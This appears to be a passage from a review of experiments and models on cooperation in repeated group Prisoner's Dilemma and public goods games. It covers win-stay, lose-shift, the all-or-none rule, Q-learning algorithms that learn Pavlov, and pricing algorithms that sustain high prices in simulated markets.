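The larger groups failed to sustain cooperation, even though the simple all-or-none rule could have sustained it at every group size in the experiment. A player who defects alone gains 3 points per partner but loses 7 per partner in the next round if the others then defect. Without errors, the rule is therefore an equilibrium at all these sizes, as long as the chance of another round is at least 3/7.

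Players in pairs cooperated nearly half the time after they had defected themselves, which is closer to Pavlov than most later two-player evidence. The payoffs may explain this. A player facing a defector earned nothing whether they cooperated or defected, so trying to restart cooperation did not reduce their earnings in that round. In most other experiments, a player who cooperates with a defector earns less that round than one who defects. The long game also gave players more time to benefit if they succeeded in restarting cooperation.

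After everyone has defected, a group is much less likely than a pair to return to full cooperation, even if its members are equally willing to try. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.45 after full defection. Both members of a pair will then cooperate in the next round 20% of the time, but all members of a group of five will do so only 2% of the time. The all-or-none rule avoids this problem only if every player is certain to cooperate after full defection. In the experiments, people in larger groups were also less willing to cooperate after full defection than people in pairs.

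In half of the sessions, the computer sometimes changed players' moves without telling them, though they knew that at least 85% of their choices would stand. The changes gave the researchers more data on situations that rarely arose naturally, such as rounds in which nearly everyone cooperated. Grujić found similar results with and without the changes, so the changes do not explain the difference between pairs and groups.

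### Do people follow the all-or-none rule?

In the Madrid groups of three to five, people who had just cooperated became steadily more likely to cooperate again as the number of other cooperators rose, with no sharp difference between one defector and none. They did not reliably stop cooperating after one member defected, and they seldom cooperated after everyone had defected.

Grujić gives more precise estimates for an experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, in which 400 people played for 25 rounds on small grids. Each player made one choice that applied to four neighbours. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the results of her fitted equations for five situations.

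| Own last move | Neighbours who cooperated | All-or-none rule | Estimated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 of 4 | 100% | 55% |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0% | 46% |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0% | 20% |
| D | 4 of 4 | 0% | 14% |
| D | 0 of 4 | 100% | 22% |

One defector among four neighbours lowered cooperation by only nine percentage points, whereas the all-or-none rule requires a drop from 100% to zero. The rule also requires everyone to cooperate after unanimous defection, but people did so in about a fifth of cases. A grid is an imperfect test because each player's neighbours also have other neighbours, so they are not all responding to the same moves. Even so, the results are broadly consistent with those from the separate groups in Madrid.

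The Madrid experiment also gave no sign that people use a longer version of the rule. Once the analysis included the last round, adding the round before it did not significantly improve predictions of people's choices. If people followed the rule with k = 2, that earlier round would matter, because they would behave differently after one unanimous round than after two.

### Moody conditional cooperation

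Many experiments have found conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when others have contributed more. The table shows a variant that depends on the player's own last move. People who have just cooperated cooperate more when others did too, while people who have just defected respond little to others' cooperation or even cooperate slightly less. Grujić calls this "moody" conditional cooperation and found it in three experiments on grids, with 169 to 625 players each, as well as in the Madrid groups.

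In its original form, moody cooperation resembles a weak version of Pavlov. After a partner cooperates, a Pavlov player cooperates if they cooperated last time and defects if they defected. Moody cooperators in the grid experiments lean the same way, but too weakly to restore cooperation as quickly as Pavlov does. A person who has defected in a group usually keeps defecting, whatever the others do.

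In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues found a different pattern in groups of four. Their participants played 20 rounds each of a group Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator paid c for each of the three others, who each received 2c. In the public goods game, participants could contribute from 0 to 25 units, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Some participants kept the same partners, while others had new ones every round.

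Cooperation declined in both games under both arrangements. With fixed partners, people cooperated more after others had cooperated, even if they themselves had defected. Their own last move affected how much they cooperated overall, but did not reverse their response to others. This behavior is less like Pavlov than the behavior on the grids.

These games were an unfavourable test of the all-or-none rule. In both, a lone defector gains exactly as much as they then lose in one round of mutual defection, so the rule with k = 1 is stable only if another round is certain and nobody makes mistakes. Neither condition held in a game of 20 rounds. In the public goods game, four people choosing among 26 possible contributions will also rarely give the same amount unless they all give everything or nothing. The Madrid groups are stronger evidence, because the rule was comfortably stable there and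 players had only two moves.

Averaging over different people may produce part of the apparent effect of a player's own last move. Suppose half the players cooperate in 80% of rounds and the other half in 20%, regardless of what anyone does. On average, players will then cooperate 68% of the time after cooperating and 32% after defecting. This could contribute to a difference in level like the one Horita and colleagues found. It does not so easily explain why people on the grids responded to others in opposite directions after cooperating and after defecting. In Madrid, according to a statistical model that allowed for individual differences, people varied greatly in their initial tendency to cooperate, but much less in how strongly they reciprocated after cooperating.

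People may instead repeat what has worked for them. Horita and colleagues compared conditional and moody cooperation with two models of reinforcement learning, in which a good payoff makes a player more likely to repeat the last move. The learning models described the choices about as well as the moody rule did, and all three did better than plain conditional cooperation. People who learn this way can therefore appear moody without following any rule about other people's behaviour.

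One of these models compares each payoff with an aspiration level, as Pavlov does, but the best-fitting level was below the lowest payoff in the game. According to this model, every result therefore strengthened the move that preceded it, and better results strengthened it more. Players tended to win and stay, but not to lose and shift. That would explain why people keep defecting after mutual defection, whereas Pavlov returns to cooperation because it treats P, the payoff for mutual defection, as a loss.

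### Group size and confidence in others

People can cooperate more or less in larger groups, depending on the game. In *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), people contributed more to a public goods game in groups of 40 than in groups of four, but cooperated less in larger groups in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In the public goods game, each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member in both sizes of group, so r/n was 0.5, with r at 2 in the small groups and 20 in the large ones. The larger groups therefore had far more to gain from cooperation, as in the simulations by Pinheiro and colleagues.

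Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed an experiment to remove such differences. Groups had two, three, four, six or nine members, and the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, defecting alone and cooperating alone were the same at every size. Payoffs in mixed groups depended on the share of other members who cooperated. Under the standard threat of permanent defection, the minimum chance of another round needed for stable cooperation is therefore the same at every size.

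In the baseline version, each player earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Other versions raised the lone defector's payoff to 22 or lowered the lone cooperator's to 2. Each person played 21 games with changing partners. The games ran in continuous time, so players could change their move at any moment. Each game ended at random, after an average of 60 seconds.

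Cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about whether the others will choose a cooperative strategy. Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, it can be a poor choice for a player who does not expect the rest of the group to cooperate.

A simplified version with separate rounds shows how quickly this risk grows. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds on average, and each player either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. With the baseline payoffs, cooperating in the first round earns 4 points less than defecting, whatever the others do. If all the others cooperate too, it brings an extra 4 points in each of the later rounds, which average nine. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that everyone else will cooperate. The table shows how likely each of the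 others must be to cooperate to reach that chance, assuming they choose independently.

| Group size n | Minimum chance that each other member cooperates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 9 | 76% |

The all-or-none rule would reduce one risk, because a group using it can recover from a mixed first round. But each player would still need to be confident that none of the n − 1 others always defects.

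Group size mattered less under the payoffs for which people cooperated less overall. Cooperation also dropped sharply when Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level between full defection and full cooperation. They suggest that partial cooperation led to escalating conflict instead of letting players build trust gradually. If so, many real groups may find it harder to cooperate than groups in experiments that allow only full cooperation or full defection, since people can usually contribute a little less without stopping altogether.

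### Groups that do not know they are in a game

Colman and colleagues tested win-stay, lose-shift in its most literal form, as a response to one's own payoff. They used the minimal social situation, the task that led Thibaut and Kelley to propose the rule. In this task, players press buttons without knowing that they affect anyone else. A player's choice has no effect on their own payoff, so there is no temptation to defect and the task is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

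In the group version, the players form a circle, and each one's choice rewards (C) or fails to reward (D) only the next player. If everyone follows win-stay, lose-shift, the result depends on the size of the group. The table shows groups in which one player starts with D, with players listed in order around the circle.

| Round | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC | DCC | DCCC |
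| 2 | DD | DDC | DDCC |
| 3 | CC | DCD | DCDC |
| 4 | CC | CDD | DDDD |
| 5 | CC | DDC | CCCC |

The pair and the group of four reach full cooperation, but the group of three cycles forever without reaching it. Groups whose size is a power of two always succeed, and odd-sized groups succeed only if all members start with the same choice. In a group of six, only four of the 64 possible starting positions lead to full cooperation. Under the all-or-none rule, success does not depend on whether the group size is odd or even, because each member responds to the whole group instead of one neighbour.

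In the first experiment, 85 people played 200 rounds in ten pairs and in five groups each of three, four and six. Each rewarded choice earned 5 pence. Nobody guessed that other people were involved. Rewarding choices became more common over time in pairs but not in the larger groups, including the groups of four, which should have succeeded.

In a second experiment, players knew that others might affect their payments, but this extra information led to no sustained improvement at any group size. In a third, players could discuss the task after every ten rounds. They made the rewarding choice 63% of the time in pairs, 53% in groups of three and 50% in groups of four.

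The players tended to follow the win-stay part of the rule but not the lose-shift part. In groups of every size, they repeated a rewarded choice about twice as often as they changed one, but after an unrewarded choice they were about as likely to repeat it as to change it. In the learning model that Horita and colleagues fitted to a quite different game, players also stayed after a win but did not reliably shift after a loss.

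Irregular responses disrupt cooperation more in a larger circle. The pair in the table needs four correct moves to reach full cooperation from its starting position, while the group of four needs 16. If each player follows the rule 90% of the time, the chance of making all these moves correctly is 66% for the pair and 19% for the group of four.

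## Learning algorithms that arrive at Pavlov

People rarely use Pavlov, but some simple computer programs learn it from their payoffs alone. Most of this research uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, and most of it concerns two players. One study also covers markets with three firms, where the programs can learn a strategy very close to the all-or-none rule.

### How Q-learning works

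A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each move after each possible outcome of the last round. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes and two moves, so the table has eight entries. Each entry estimates the total payoff from making that move now and the best available moves afterwards, with every round counting δ times as much as the one before. The learner usually makes the move with the higher value, but sometimes explores by trying another, which affects play in the same way as an implementation error. After each round it updates one entry:

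new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × highest value after the new outcome).

The learning rate α determines how far a single result moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, and the learner estimates the value of cooperating after mutual defection at 5. It tries cooperating, the partner cooperates too, and the learner earns 8. If the better move after mutual cooperation has a value of 12, the estimate rises from 5 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.6 × 12), or 6.02.

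### Where learning can settle

A rule is a self-consistent end point if a learner whose partner uses that rule ends up with values that make the same rule its best choice. The last outcome affects these values only through the partner's next move, so if the partner responds to two outcomes in the same way, the learner has the same values and the same best move after both.

This excludes tit-for-tat. The table lists outcomes with the learner's own move first.

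| Rule used by both players | Partner cooperates after | Learner should cooperate after |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | nothing | nothing |
| Grim | CC | CC |
| Pavlov | CC, DD | CC, DD |
| Tit-for-tat | CC, CD | CC, DC |

A tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's last move, so it cooperates after both CC and CD. The learner therefore has the same values in both cases, but to play tit-for-tat it would have to cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Pavlov avoids this conflict because both players respond to whether their moves matched.

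A rule must have matching columns, and the moves it prescribes must also have the highest values. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that only unconditional defection, Grim and Pavlov pass both tests. Kim and colleagues found that the same three rules are best replies to themselves. Pavlov qualifies only if δ exceeds the usual threshold, (T − R)/(R − P), and exploration is rare.

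### From defection to Pavlov

The strategy the learners settle on depends on where they start. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two learners who begin by always defecting can move to Pavlov if their starting values are optimistic enough. The proof assumes self-play, meaning that both players use the same table.

The example has δ = 0.6 and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 9 and c = 1. This favours Pavlov, because b/c is 9 and Pavlov needs only about 2.7 at that δ. The outcome depends on three benchmarks.

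| Course of play | Total value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | P/(1 − δ) | 0 |
| Both alternate, starting with defection | (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) | 7.5 |
| Both always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) | 20 |

Without exploration, the proof requires the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection to lie between the first two benchmarks. The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between the last two and exceed the starting value of defecting after mutual defection.

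The following starting values meet these conditions. After mutual defection, cooperating has a value of 5 and defecting a value of 8. After mutual cooperation, cooperating has a value of 10 and defecting a value of 12. Defecting also has the higher value after mixed outcomes, so the learners initially defect whatever the previous outcome was. With a learning rate of 0.1, play goes through three phases.

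| Rounds | Current rule | Play | What the learners discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Always defect | DD every round | The value of defecting after DD falls from 8 to 4.9 |
| 13–18 | Lose-shift | CC and DD alternate | The value of defecting after CC falls from 12 to 9.9 |
| 19 onwards | Pavlov | CC every round | The value of cooperating after CC rises from 10 towards 20 |

In the first phase, defecting earns nothing, and its value falls until cooperating after mutual defection has a higher value. The learners then follow the lose-shift rule, (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection. As they alternate between cooperation and defection, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls below that of continuing to cooperate. This change turns lose-shift into Pavlov, which steady cooperation then reinforces.

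Learners with less optimistic initial value estimates can get stuck. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 0, they never try it. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 7.5, they alternate between cooperation and defection forever.

With exploration, the guarantee is weaker. If the exploration and learning rates are low enough, the learners reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. Bertrand and colleagues call both rules cooperative, but two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. In simulations with 100 runs per combination of settings, cooperation was most common when both rates were low, and no run reached it when the exploration rate was 20%.

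The researchers also replaced the table with a small neural network. Its starting values are hard to set directly, so they first trained it against a partner who moved at random. This taught the network to defect, but also gave it optimistic values because the partner cooperated half the time. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%, and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. It took a different route from the one in the proof. It first learned to cooperate after the other player defected, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and later returned to defecting after a mixed outcome.

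### What a shared table leaves out

The proof without exploration never uses the payoffs T and S, which arise only when one player defects alone. That never happens here, because the players share a table and start from the same outcome, so they always make the same move. Bertrand and colleagues assume that δ is high enough for Pavlov to be stable, but these learners would reach Pavlov even if δ were lower than that.

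The argument extends to groups for the same reason. Suppose n players share one table in a public goods game, begin after a round in which nobody contributed, and never explore. They go through the same three phases, with R = (r − 1)c and P = 0. Mixed rounds never occur, so the table still prescribes defection after them. Groups of any size therefore end up with the all-or-none rule.

Learning with a shared table is much easier than learning separately. If one separate learner starts cooperating after mutual defection before the other does, it earns S and lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. In a larger group, more players have to change their behaviour at about the same time. Bertrand and colleagues regard the shared table as the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners moved among several rules but used Pavlov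 most of the time on average.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found Pavlov less often. They ran 1,000 pairs of separate learners for each of 12 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared them with people who played the same games. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R = 32, 40 or 48. The table shows the results for δ = 0.95 with their main algorithm settings.

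| R | Minimum δ for Pavlov | Learned Pavlov | Learned lose-shift | Learned to always defect | Cooperation by algorithms | Cooperation by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | never stable | 10% | 2% | 34% | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 18% | 9% | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.09 | 10% | 64% | 3% | 60% | 88% |

When the reward for mutual cooperation was highest, most learners stopped at lose-shift, the halfway point in the proof. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, because two lose-shift players alternate between earning R and P, while a player who always defects against lose-shift alternates between T and P. Always defecting gains only 2 points every two rounds when R is 48, compared with 10 when R is 40. This probably helps explain why lose-shift was so much more common at 48. Learners also explored less over time, so their values could stop changing before they discovered the better reply.

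When the researchers substantially increased the algorithms' exploration, Pavlov became the most common rule on average across the four games in which R was at least 40 and δ at least 0.9. At the highest exploration level, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people did when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48.

When R was 32, 92% of the algorithms learned to always defect, even with δ at 0.95 and the highest level of exploration. Kasberger and colleagues describe Pavlov as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game, but a player can profit by defecting repeatedly against it because T + P (75) is greater than 2R (64). The algorithms can also fail to learn Pavlov where it is stable. With R at 40 and δ at 0.75, nearly 99% learned to always defect under the main settings.

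Pavlov also depended on having a regular partner. In other simulations, learners played in pairs but changed partners within a pool of ten after each repeated game. Lose-shift disappeared, Pavlov nearly disappeared, and Grim became the main cooperative rule. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. These were still two-player games, but they suggest that learners have more trouble coordinating on Pavlov when they face a variety of partners.

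### Markets with two and three firms

Economists study these algorithms partly because some firms use self-learning software to set prices. Sellers who cooperate keep prices high, so a rule that is good at sustaining cooperation harms their customers.

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) simulated markets in which two or three firms sell identical goods to 60 customers. Firms have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Each customer buys one unit at the lowest price if it is at most 4, and firms that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally. Joint profit is highest at a price of 4, and the competitive benchmark is 1. Each algorithm has its own table, responds to the prices in the last round and has a δ of 0.95.

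The best algorithm at each market size learned almost the same rule. It charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. If 4 counts as cooperation and 1 as defection, this is the all-or-none rule with k = 1. The three-firm version departs from the rule after a few combinations of prices; for example, it can charge 3 after prices of 4, 4 and 2. These combinations never occurred among the algorithms once they had finished learning, and they made up about 1% of rounds in later experiments with people.

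Werner ran ten million simulations for each market size, varying the learning rate and the amount of exploration. The table shows how often the algorithms learned Pavlov-like rules, counting versions of these rules with other high and low prices.

| Learned behaviour | Two firms, all settings | Two firms, 100 best | Three firms, all settings | Three firms, 100 best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov-like | 34% | 100% | 4% | 37% |
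| Punishes for longer | 31% | 0% | 24% | 53% |
| Always charges 1 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |

Werner selected the 100 best algorithms using a score that combined expected profit with how often their choices were best replies. The score averaged profit over every possible combination of last-round prices, so it favoured rules that return to high prices after a disruption. Pavlov's strong showing among them is therefore partly due to this score, although a measure that considered only the prices at which learning settled selected similar rules.

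Learning is also harder with more firms, because the table grows while the algorithm still updates only one entry per round. Two firms can produce 36 combinations of prices, and three can produce 216. With six possible choices after each combination, the table has 216 entries for two firms, 1,296 for three and 46,656 for five.

The learned rule has a more basic problem with three firms, which the profits per round make clear.

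| Behaviour | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Everyone charges 1 | 30 | 20 |
| One firm charges 3 while the rest charge 4 | 180 for that firm | 180 for that firm |
| One firm repeatedly undercuts and then accepts a round of punishment | 105 on average | 100 on average |

The rule is stable at this δ with two firms, because repeated undercutting earns less than cooperation. Repeated undercutting earns more than cooperation when there are three firms, so the rule is not an equilibrium then, even though some of the best algorithms learned it.

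A longer punishment would solve this. With n firms, a firm that undercuts gains 180 − 240/n once and loses 180/n in each round of punishment. If firms don't discount later rounds, the punishment must last at least n − 4/3 rounds, which means one round for two firms, two for three and nine for ten. In the public goods game, one round is enough for a group of any size if r is 2 and nobody makes mistakes. The market needs more because a firm that undercuts takes all the customers, so its gain is much larger relative to its share of the joint profit.

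More than half of the best three-firm algorithms used longer punishments, which fits the need for them. These algorithms remembered only one round, so they had to keep track of the punishment by charging different prices at different stages. Of these longer punishments, 81% appeared only once, and they depended closely on the rivals the algorithm had trained with, so an algorithm that uses one may have trouble cooperating with anyone else.

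### People and algorithms in the same market

Werner then had 313 people compete in the same markets, some with only other people and others with one or two copies of the best algorithm. The algorithms no longer learned during the experiment. The table shows average market prices, and those for all-algorithm markets come from separate simulations.

| Number of firms | People only | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
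|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference, but two algorithms charged almost the full monopoly price. With three firms, a single algorithm appeared to make the market more competitive, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Adding a second algorithm raised the price significantly. People learned to cooperate better over three repeated games. In the last game, three people charged an average of 2.40, which was not significantly different from the price three algorithms set.

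The price is low with one algorithm because of the all-or-none rule. After a mixed round, all three firms must charge 1 before the algorithm will return to 4. Both people must charge 4 in that same round, or it will go back to 1. Most pairs of people never managed this. In a market with two algorithms, only one person has to respond correctly.

That person can also exploit the algorithms. Werner estimated that 48% of people who faced two algorithms always cooperated in the last repeated game, 29% repeatedly undercut them and 22% always charged 1. Undercutting was the most profitable of these strategies. Against a single algorithm in a two-firm market, 61% always cooperated and 29% repeatedly undercut it, although undercutting did not pay there.

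In a further experiment, Werner paired one person with two algorithms that punished for longer and could not be exploited. Cooperation was weaker and prices were lower than with the Pavlov-like algorithms, apparently because people found the more complex rules harder to understand.

Werner reports a different result for tit-for-tat. In 2023, Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg found that one tit-for-tat algorithm made three-firm markets more collusive than markets with only people. Whether people knew they faced an algorithm made no difference. Normann and Sternberg's market was simpler than Werner's, so the contrast may not be due to the rule alone. But their finding shows that a single algorithm does not always disrupt cooperation in a group of three.

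Firms can also choose whether to use an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) offered Werner's algorithm to people in two-firm markets, where its rule is stable. The 300 participants played five repeated games. Some set all prices themselves, some could hand control to the algorithm for a whole game, and others could receive recommendations they were free to ignore.

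| Treatment | Average price in first game | Average price in fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Option to hand over control | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Option to receive recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The option to hand over control initially raised prices, but by the fifth game both forms of access had lowered them. When both people in a market handed over control, they always obtained the monopoly price. But about half of the markets in that treatment had one algorithm and one person, and their prices were lower.

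Recommendations were more popular, and both firms accepted them in 62% to 72% of markets. But participants could still undercut, and the algorithm then recommended punishment. They tended to follow that advice, but after both firms had charged 1, they often did not follow the algorithm's recommendation to return to 4. People playing the Prisoner's Dilemma without an algorithm rarely return to cooperation after both have defected either.
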